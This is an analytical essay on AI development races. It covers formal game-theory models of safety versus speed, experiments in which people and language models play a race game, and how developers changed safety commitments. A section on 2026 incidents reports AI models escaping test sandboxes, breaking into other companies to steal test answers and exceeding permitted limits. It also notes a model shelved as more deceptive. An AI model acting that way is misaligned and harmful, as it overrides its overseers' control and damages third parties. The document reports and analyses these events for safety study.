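The starting point of 0.5 is also high compared with nonplus's estimate of 23%, of which 8 points come from routes that involve only the head of a company. Suppose a new rival removed all 8 points, cutting *p* from 0.23 to 0.15, and raised *d* from 0.10 to 0.15 as before. With *u* at 0.4, joining gives 0.774 and staying out gives 0.776. Even preventing every takeover by a company head alone would not quite offset five extra points of disaster risk, unless the rival also made takeovers by governments less likely.

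The rule can justify very large risks when people are afraid enough of losing. If *u* is zero, so that dominance is as bad as disaster, the follower in the table should race even if racing raises the chance of disaster to 35%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who can't accept falling behind a rival might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

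The rule can also fail when several developers apply it at once. Say one company joins and changes the numbers as in the first example, raising the value at *u* = 0.4 to 0.697. A second company then joins. It cuts *p* only from 0.30 to 0.25, because the leader already has a close rival, but adds another five points to *d*, so the value falls to 0.680. The second company should have stayed out, but if both decide at the same time, each may think it is the first.

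## What do formal models say about competition and safety?

Developers who fear being dominated by a rival have a reason to spend less time on safety, so the chance of disaster depends partly on how bad they think a rival's victory would be. Game theorists have built several small models of this effect. In most of them, closer competition makes disaster more likely, but the models differ on how much, and on whether rivals who see the danger can stop racing.

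### Why a close rival makes the leader less safe

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

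A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing.

1. Say the leader chooses safety *s*. The second team can overtake it only by making up the gap, which means cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ.
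2. If the second team does this, it wins, and its expected value is about *s* − Δ.
3. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is *s*(1 − *e*), which is the chance that the leader's AI works times what the second team thinks that is worth.
4. It therefore holds back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

So the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1. If the leader were any safer, the second team would lower its own safety and overtake it.

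If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the gap between the best two of *n* teams is on average 1/(*n* + 1). With *e* at 1, the leader's safety equals the gap, so the chance of disaster is *n*/(*n* + 1). That is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Less enmity makes the race safer:

| Number of teams | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% | 23% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% | 32% |
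| 5 | 83% | 67% | 45% |

Enmity in this model can come from commercial rivalry or dislike, but it also captures fear of a rival's dominance. Someone who values a safe but dominated world at 0.4 has an enmity of 0.6, and so a stronger reason to race than someone who values it at 0.8 and has an enmity of 0.2. In a two-team race, the chance of disaster is 48% if both teams have an enmity of 0.6 and 19% if both have an enmity of 0.2. The motive for racing therefore lowers safety even if no one joins the race or speeds up.

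In this model, a new team affects safety only if it ranks first or second, because only the gap between the top two teams matters. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and *e* is 1, so its safety is 30%. A newcomer in third place leaves that unchanged, but one just 0.1 behind the leader cuts it to 10%. Yet the close rival is also the newcomer that would do most to prevent dominance. If the leader pulls further ahead, it becomes both safer and more dominant.

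The percentages themselves mean little, though the direction of the effect is more believable. They depend on the assumption that being reckless can make up for almost any lack of skill. If capabilities range from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, so that skill matters much more, the chance of disaster with *e* at 1 falls to 19% for two teams and 39% for five.

The model also assumes that whoever finishes first gets everything, however close the others are, so adding teams can't make dominance less likely. We can therefore use it to study the harm competition does, but not the benefit that people who race hope for.

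### Is it dangerous to know how close rivals are?

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities or their own. In an example with two teams, *e* is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows neither capability improves its odds only slightly by cutting safety a little, but two teams that know they are almost level can see that a small cut would decide the race.

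If this were generally true, publishing test scores for frontier models would be hazardous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that whether it is true depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. In the older model, a team that is slightly ahead always wins, but real research involves luck. If the chance of winning followed a logistic curve, for example, a team with a 0.1 lead might win 73% of the time in a fairly decisive race and 52% of the time in one decided mostly by luck.

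Openness between rivals can either reduce competition or intensify it. Rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, because the one behind has little to gain from cutting corners and the one ahead has little to fear, while those who discover they are close compete harder. In a very decisive race, where luck matters little, openness increases the danger, but as luck becomes more important, openness usually makes the race safer. More decisive races are also usually more dangerous, whatever the rivals know.

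The same line of work drops the assumption that only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. If a losing team's AI can also do serious harm, the danger increases because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take fewer safety precautions, and because each team may rely on the others' safety work instead of doing its own.

Competition for customers isn't very decisive, since a company with a slightly worse model still sells plenty. But the race to AGI could be very decisive if, as some people fear, the first company to automate its research would leave the others behind for good. A month's lead at that point could then determine the winner. People who take the danger of dominance most seriously should therefore worry most about companies learning that they are nearly tied. It may be too late to prevent this, at least for released models, because companies can test one another's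 products.

### Why a worse disaster might not slow anyone down

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a large danger might not change when AGI is deployed, because the player that waits suffers from the disaster too.

There are two players. The first to deploy AGI pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AGI works and creates a prize *V*, of which the loser gets a share *S* and the winner gets the rest. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are

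first to deploy: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

other player: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

A player wants to go first if the upper line is larger than the lower one. The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels, leaving

(1 − 2*S*)π*V* > *I*.

If one player will deploy AGI anyway, the size of a possible disaster doesn't affect whether it is better to go first or second, because both players suffer the disaster either way. Suppose the AGI has an 80% chance of working, the prize is 20, going first costs 10, a disaster costs each player 100, and the loser gets no prize. Going first is worth 16 − 20 − 10 = −14, and going second is worth −20. So each player tries to go first, although both would get zero if nobody deployed. If the disaster costs 1,000 instead, the payoffs are −194 and −200, and going first is still better by 6.

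Tan calls the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 12.5 to 37.5 when the disaster costs 100, and from 12.5 to 262.5 when it costs 1,000. A worse disaster doesn't change the smallest prize for which players deploy, but it widens the range in which deploying is a mistake. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive as long as its enemy is deterred too. Waiting avoids the disaster in that case, so players have a stronger reason to wait when war would be more destructive.

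The result depends heavily on the loser's share of the prize, *S*, being close to zero. The prize that triggers deployment is *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π], which rises with *S*. With the same numbers, it is 12.5 if the loser gets nothing, 25 if the loser gets a quarter and 62.5 if the loser gets 40%. At 40% the suicide region has vanished, so anyone who deploys expects to gain from it. If the prize is split equally, nobody gains by going first. Sharing the prize weakens the race because it reduces what a player loses by letting the other win.

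A penalty on the deployer works from the other side. Suppose the first to deploy must also pay *P* if its AGI fails. The other player doesn't pay this, so it doesn't cancel, and the condition for going first becomes

(1 − 2*S*)π*V* > *I* + (1 − π)*P*.

If the loser gets nothing, a penalty of 100 raises the trigger from 12.5 to 37.5. A penalty of 200, or twice *D*, raises it to 62.5, the point where deployment becomes worthwhile for the two players together. Tan accepts that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller penalty still helps. Judging deployment by the two players' combined payoff is also too lenient, because a real catastrophe would harm everyone else as well.

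The risk of disaster cancels out only because the other player will deploy anyway, with an AGI that is just as likely to fail. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the race has not started and each of two players can still hold back. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of moving first.

A numerical example shows the difference. Suppose both players are holding back, and breaking ranks would bring an advantage worth 10 but create a one-in-five chance of a disaster with a loss of 100. The expected loss of 20 exceeds the gain, so a sensible player keeps holding back. The disaster affects this choice because breaking ranks would create the danger, whereas in Tan's game the danger is already coming. But restraint is only one of two stable outcomes in the other model, and a player who expects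 its rival to race will still race.

The two models therefore differ on the first premise of the argument for racing, that someone will build AGI soon whatever this developer does. A developer that accepts this premise is playing Tan's game. If both players accept it, they make it true by racing, even if each would have held back had it trusted the other.

Tan also considers a player who thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's. If the chances of success are π(self) and π(rival), going first is worth an extra *D* × [π(self) − π(rival)], which Tan calls the saviour premium. If a developer thinks its AGI has an 80% chance of working and its rival's has 70%, and *D* is 100, the premium is 10. That is enough to cover the whole cost of deployment, so the developer would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. If *D* is 1,000, the premium is 100. The incentive to go first is therefore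 strongest for developers who most fear catastrophe and are most confident that their own AGI is safer than a rival's.

Speeding up can be sensible if a developer really is safer than its rival and the rival would deploy. But if two developers each believe they are the safer one, both will speed up, even though at least one of them is wrong.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes a similar trap that depends on the number of firms. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and more competition pushes them towards speed. Up to a critical number of firms, each expects to gain if someone achieves AGI. Above that number, each expects to lose but races anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they were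 in the market, so "they may as well participate".

### When rivals can see each other stop

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both said at Davos that they would favour slowing down if every competitor did the same. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask what prevents such a coordinated slowdown. Firms have more room for restraint in their model than in Tan's, largely because a firm that stops keeps earning money from the technology it already has.

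In one model, each of two firms develops AI until it decides to stop for good. Going further brings a firm more profit and takes profit from its rival. It also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever, and this risk disappears only when both have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always has a limit. At some point, a firm would stop even if it believed its rival would stay where it was. It can safely stop there because the rival will see this and have no reason to continue. The firms may stop earlier, but the one that goes further will always go at least as far as a monopolist would, so competition tends to push the technology beyond what a single firm would choose.

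The result changes if each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps working, and it still faces the risk of disaster from that work. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing its plan alone, even though disaster is then certain.

In the paper's main numerical example, racing until disaster is self-enforcing only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. This assumes the model's unit of time is a year, so that firms discount future profits by about 10% a year and a race brings disaster after one year on average. Stopping together is worth about eight times as much as racing, so even a small chance that the rival notices in time makes stopping first worthwhile. AI companies would surely notice sooner,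 since staff talk and new models stop appearing.

Distrust is more dangerous. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop, whatever happens, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both would have been willing to stop. With the same figures and an average delay of two years, the firms can stop together only if each thinks there is at least a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop. A firm becomes willing to stop first, without knowing what the other is doing, when that chance reaches about 17%.

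These thresholds are surprisingly low, but they come from an example in which racing is close to suicidal. A firm that thinks disaster is unlikely, or that it can handle the risk, might not want to stop even if it trusted its rival completely. The model also assumes that both firms judge the danger correctly. Disagreement about the risk could prevent an agreement as easily as distrust could, and closer monitoring would not resolve it.

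Better monitoring can make things worse. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is reasonable. If firms take more than about 2.3 years on average to see that a rival has stopped, both can stop together. If the delay is shorter, each is tempted to carry on until it has seen the other stop, because it loses little by waiting for confirmation. Since both reason this way, neither stops. A firm becomes willing to stop first only when the delay falls below about seven months, because its rival will then respond quickly. An agreement to slow down might therefore need very good monitoring, and a partial improvement could undo a fragile understanding that already existed.

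### Races played by people and language models

In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, 340 people recruited online completed a race in pairs, each playing a technology company. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last.

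Unsafe play also earned more in each round. Two safe players earned 1 unit each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If one played safe and the other unsafe, the safe player earned 0.6 and the unsafe one 2.4. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

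People played unsafe most of the time, even when the maximum risk was very high.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Share of unsafe choices from round two |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

The researchers had predicted in advance that people facing a 90% maximum would play more safely than people facing 60%, but they didn't. A separate test of how much people liked gambling also didn't predict who would play unsafely. The researchers added the 10% group later, and it played significantly less safely than the other two.

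The high rate of unsafe play at 90% is less reckless than it looks. If both players are always safe in a nine-round game, they tie and get 59 units each. If one plays unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, for an expected 99 units. Two safe players are therefore always tempted to break the tie. The race is about as decisive as a race can be, since a half-step lead is enough to win. A smaller reward for narrow victories might well have produced much safer play.

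The clearest pattern was imitation. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds that a player chose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The paper's title emphasises falling behind, but the evidence linking that to unsafe play is weaker. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely mainly when both players had just chosen safe, and this link was barely statistically significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in the other. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, those who were ahead tended to play less safely. The researchers had not planned any of these analyses in advance, and the results don't establish causation.

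Formal models also leave open whether laggards are reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, that state will hold back from a risky technology until it catches up. If the hostility is strong, it may not hold back.

The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less safe, because everyone in it had a rival. A fair test would have some people develop the technology alone and others race against several competitors. The loser in the experiment also never suffered a setback, whereas the loser of a real race might die in a disaster the winner caused.

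In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54%, and three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. Most of the models varied much less from game to game than people did. GPT-5-nano was almost always cautious, while people showed all eleven patterns of play the researchers identified.

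In races with three to five players, unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, which is some evidence against the simple prediction that more players make a race more reckless. Falling behind also had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano normally played unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. When its instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it played unsafe more often when leading or tied for the lead (63%) than when last (50%).

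A model's choices in such a game may be weak evidence of strategic reasoning. The researchers tested whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. Larger models may do better, but differences between their choices could still reflect how each reacts to the words "safe" and "unsafe". Those differences don't show how the companies that made the models behave.

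### How much depends on the assumptions?

The formal models share several simplifications, and changing them can make the race much safer without removing the basic problem.

**Winner takes all.** Models with a single winner fit the period just before a possible takeover much better than they fit the present. Second place is worth a great deal today, and no leading company loses everything when another releases a better model. If the loser can expect 40% of the prize, the example above no longer has a suicide region.

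This is a problem for the argument for racing. Its second premise, that the first company to build AGI could gain lasting dominance, implies that the loser might get very little. Someone who finds that premise convincing should also expect strong pressure to cut corners. The pressure depends on what developers believe, so if they all think the winner will take everything, they will act as if that were true, even if second place would have turned out to be comfortable.

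In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each unit of safety slows a team by the same amount. But some work, such as getting a model to follow instructions reliably, can make it both safer and easier to sell. If safety slows a team only half as much, its score becomes *c* − *s*/2. Repeating the earlier derivation then gives the leader a safety of 2Δ/*e*, the same as if enmity had halved. With *e* at 1, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 42% for two teams and from 83% to 67% for five. Safety methods that slow development less can therefore help as much as better relations between rivals, and a developer can work on them without anyone else's agreement.

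Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues get their result about the number of firms by dividing a fixed pool of resources among more of them, so it doesn't cover a newcomer that brings its own money. They find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety, but beyond the critical number of firms it makes AGI more dangerous. If rivals believe one firm's commitment to go slowly, they should slow down somewhat too, since they have less to fear from it, so holding back alone isn't necessarily futile.

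Most of these models allow for one catastrophe but no smaller accidents before it. A smaller accident might make real developers more careful, but Tan doubts they would become careful enough, because a warning doesn't change what the winner gets. In the earlier example, suppose an accident convinces both players that AGI has only a 50% chance of working, instead of 80%. The smallest prize that triggers deployment rises only from 12.5 to 20, while the prize needed to justify the risk to the deployer rises from 37.5 to 120. The players become slightly more reluctant to deploy when they should become much more reluctant. An accident could still help by persuading governments to intervene, which these players cannot do.

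The basic models don't include a regulator. Suppose one could force every team in the model by Armstrong and colleagues to have a safety level of at least 0.5. With *e* at 1, the second team would drop to that minimum. The leader could then have a safety level of 0.5 + Δ, because it would still be Δ ahead in capability. The chance of disaster would fall from 67% to 21% for two teams and from 83% to 34% for five. Both are below the 50% risk at the minimum safety level, because the leader could use its whole advantage to be safer than the law requires.

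Much of this benefit disappears if the rule covers only the leader. The less capable team could then go below the minimum and would build the AI first whenever it was less than 0.5 behind, which happens three times out of four with two teams. The chance of disaster would be 62.5%, hardly better than with no rule.

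## Have racing developers cut corners or raised standards?

Racing developers have done both. Safety practices that take little time have spread from one developer to another. But Anthropic's most demanding promise, to pause if its safeguards fell behind, lasted less than two and a half years. Competition is a fairly good explanation for why Anthropic dropped that promise, but a weaker one for the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers.

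### How the race to the top should work

In November 2026, Amodei described how one careful developer could make all the others safer. It can publish its safety methods for rivals to adopt, and detailed analyses of the risks to help the public oversee the industry. If talented people prefer to work for a company with responsible practices, other companies also have a reason to adopt similar ones.

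Amodei's evidence comes mostly from hiring. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This is believable, because good AI researchers are scarce and adopting a safety practice may be cheaper than outbidding Anthropic for them. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check how often this happens. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) suspects that some candidates mention a practice mainly to show Anthropic that they would fit in. Other companies would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits, though he thinks the effects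 are usually good anyway.

Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to go faster as well as to be more careful. Whether the added care outweighs the added speed depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. If competent engineering and moderate caution are enough, as Amodei's argument requires, then spreading good practice could remove most of the danger. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. If he is right, rivals that copy them become only slightly safer while building AI faster.

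### What have rivals copied?

Frontier safety frameworks are the best-documented case. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out dangerous capabilities to test for and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, reports that this was the first such framework published by a company and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

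Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success and writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both followed "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. Governments were also asking for frameworks then. Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to publish frameworks at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit.

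Anthropic probably made the first few frameworks appear sooner and influenced their contents. Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's. But most of the 11 companies might well have published something anyway once governments asked. California, New York and the European Union have since made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers, and Anthropic's example helped shape those rules. This influence on the law may be Anthropic's most lasting effect, because a company can't drop a legal requirement when a competitor gets ahead.

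Anthropic's other example is its classifiers, which are filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic built them to meet its own policy and switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Some other companies now have similar filters for biological weapons. Those companies had their own reasons to want filters, including fear of lawsuits, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic influenced them.

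Developers have also begun to accept the same outside scrutiny. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the companies that build them. Competition did not stop the four companies from joining, but because METR organised the exercise, their participation is weak evidence that any of them copied another.

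Anthropic can also be the follower. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had attacked another company. *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, reports that this prompted Anthropic to search for similar incidents of its own. Anthropic found some and published them within two weeks of the first news of the attack. This is close to what Amodei describes, except that the example came from OpenAI's embarrassment.

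All these practices are fairly easy to adopt. Writing a framework or admitting a few evaluators doesn't put a developer months behind. A stronger test of the race to the top is whether developers also adopt and keep practices that could delay them that long.

### The promise to pause

Under its original policy, Anthropic would stop developing and deploying more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. It dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund describe several related changes.

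| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and deployment | No commitment to pause |
| Protecting models from theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment at higher capability levels | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Anthropic must make the case that risks are acceptable | Recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" |
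| Existing chemical and biological safeguards | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Assessment of overall risk | No regular report | A published report every three to six months |

One reason Anthropic gave was that falling behind would let less responsible developers take the lead and leave it unable to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported.

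Other reasons had less to do with rivals. Anthropic had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. The policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since this could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Some of the safeguards it might eventually need were also beyond any company's ability. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

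A developer without competitors would have had the same trouble with its tests and with state hackers, but it could have waited and kept its position while losing some revenue. Competition is therefore a much better explanation for why Anthropic gave up the pause than for why the policy needed rewriting. Mowshowitz similarly writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that press reports blaming competitive pressure left a lot out, but that the explanation "doesn't seem wrong".

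Still, this explanation deserves a little suspicion, because a company that weakens a promise would rather blame its rivals than admit that it wants the money. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks Anthropic's efforts to prevent harm fell short from the start, because its policy concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected the ordinary harm that chatbots already do. In her view, Anthropic has now dropped a "veneer of safety". If she is right, competition showed that the promise was already weak and did little to change the company.

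The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and conclude that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping one it wouldn't follow. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have harmed the company more than publishing a worrying report.

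Both versions of Anthropic's policy depended on what rivals did, but the starting point changed. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. If two developers each adopt a burdensome safeguard only when the other has it, they could both have it or both lack it indefinitely without breaking their own rules. They would start with the safeguard under the old policy and without it under the new one.

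The exception for a clear lead is awkward for anyone who fears one developer dominating, because Anthropic would be most careful when it was furthest ahead. The simplest formal models of AI races predict the same pattern.

Anthropic's rivals can copy a weaker policy as easily as a strong one. Williams and Freund worry that some will use the change as an excuse to lower their own commitments without adding anything like Anthropic's new reports. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up AI development, which pressures everyone to weaken their commitments further. But version 3.0 also includes a promise that could raise standards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards work better than its own, it will make a significant effort to match them, as long as the cost is comparable. This cost limit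 probably excludes the safeguards for which a promise would matter most.

### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, announced that an autonomous cyberattack had hit its systems. A few days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible, including the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills in a closed environment, with their usual safeguards removed. The models escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, though nobody had told them to. They also hacked other companies, and OpenAI took several days to notice that they had escaped.

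Anthropic's incidents began differently, during security tests in which someone had misconfigured the internet connection. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems. The same outside partner built all the tests, and the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three incidents. It then discovered that the search had missed a group of records, and in August it found a fourth incident, which dated from January. A wider search of roughly 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

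In a third set of tests, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the intended limits in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

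Competition can't explain all of these testing failures. The British institute has no customers to win, yet it too gave a model more freedom than was safe. A mistake in setting up a connection directly caused Anthropic's four incidents, and a company with no rivals could have made the same mistake.

Racing could still have contributed to these incidents in two ways. Developers train models to keep going until they finish a task, partly because customers pay for agents that do, and the same persistence can lead a model to bypass a restriction. But a monopolist would want useful agents too, so this pressure would be weaker without rivals but wouldn't disappear. Racing more plausibly weakened monitoring. OpenAI took days to notice that its models had escaped, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest incident. Checking records carefully takes staff and computing power that a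 company in a hurry would rather use for the next model. No published account shows that either company refused money or time for such checks because of a rival, so the link to racing remains a reasonable suspicion.

METR's president told a Senate subcommittee in September about patterns in agent risks across the industry (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Several developers have had trouble, which makes it harder to blame one careless company. But the cause could be competition, or it could be that they all train their models in similar ways and nobody yet knows how to make the results reliable.

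Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic each later reported slowing down reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, to improve safety. Competition evidently left them some room to slow down, but they did so only after a public attack or the discovery of one.

### Staff who left

On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention over the following days, which grew as the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Coxon accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Anthropic answered that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the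 industry and had always been open about the risks, and it pointed to its testing and its scaling policy. City AM says this policy sets out when to slow development, but the policy's commitment to pause had been removed more than six months earlier.

Earlier departures fit the race to the top better. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month. Former employees quoted in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) said Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with the technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Amodei and Altman.

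When Leike left, OpenAI lost a leading safety researcher to a competitor, a loss that should push it to improve. Coxon's resignation doesn't put the same pressure on Anthropic, because he objected to its building more advanced AI at all, and no rival at the frontier could offer him a job that met this objection. Competition for researchers can therefore reward the most careful company in the race, but it doesn't give companies a reason to slow down.

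A resignation also doesn't show whether competition caused the problem. Coxon's fear of extinction could apply to a single developer with no rivals. More direct evidence comes from an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which over a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed in July. They wrote that competitive pressure makes it difficult for any single company or country to slow down, and asked the American government to support work on tools for slowing down together. These employees see how decisions get made, and they were criticising the conditions under which their own employers work. They could still be overestimating the pressure, since their managers would be likely to tell them that rivals won't let the company slow down.

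### Holding models back

OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, explained that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do.

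The decision set OpenAI back, because it was behind Anthropic at the time and went without a new flagship model for longer than it had planned. But a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so the delay was probably between two and six weeks. That is long enough to affect sales, but short compared with the lead of a few months that people worry about. It also isn't clear that OpenAI was putting safety ahead of business. Companies don't want to buy an agent that deceives them or exceeds its permissions, especially from a developer whose models had broken into other firms that summer, so competition for customers may have favoured caution in this case.

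Anthropic went further on 30 November. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development. Amodei wrote that the pause would last until Anthropic had better filters against misuse. Anthropic also delayed training its next model. It had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, so it was not acting on that promise.

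Anthropic already had the best public model, so it could hold back the next one for a while without falling behind. It had also just raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). In September, Karpf (2026) had written in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's concern seemed genuine but that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". The pause came 11 days after the sale, which supports Karpf. A more generous reading is that the filters fell behind only when Anthropic's newest models became more capable. The timing alone can't settle which is right.

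Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but it does less to address concerns about dominance because the developer can still use the model itself. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which limits this advantage only slightly. A pause in releases can therefore both widen and hide a leader's real advantage, just as withholding models for commercial reasons would.

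Rivals also can't rely much on a voluntary pause. Anthropic can end its pause whenever it decides that its filters are good enough, and OpenAI can change the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into decisions in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

### METR's review of the leader

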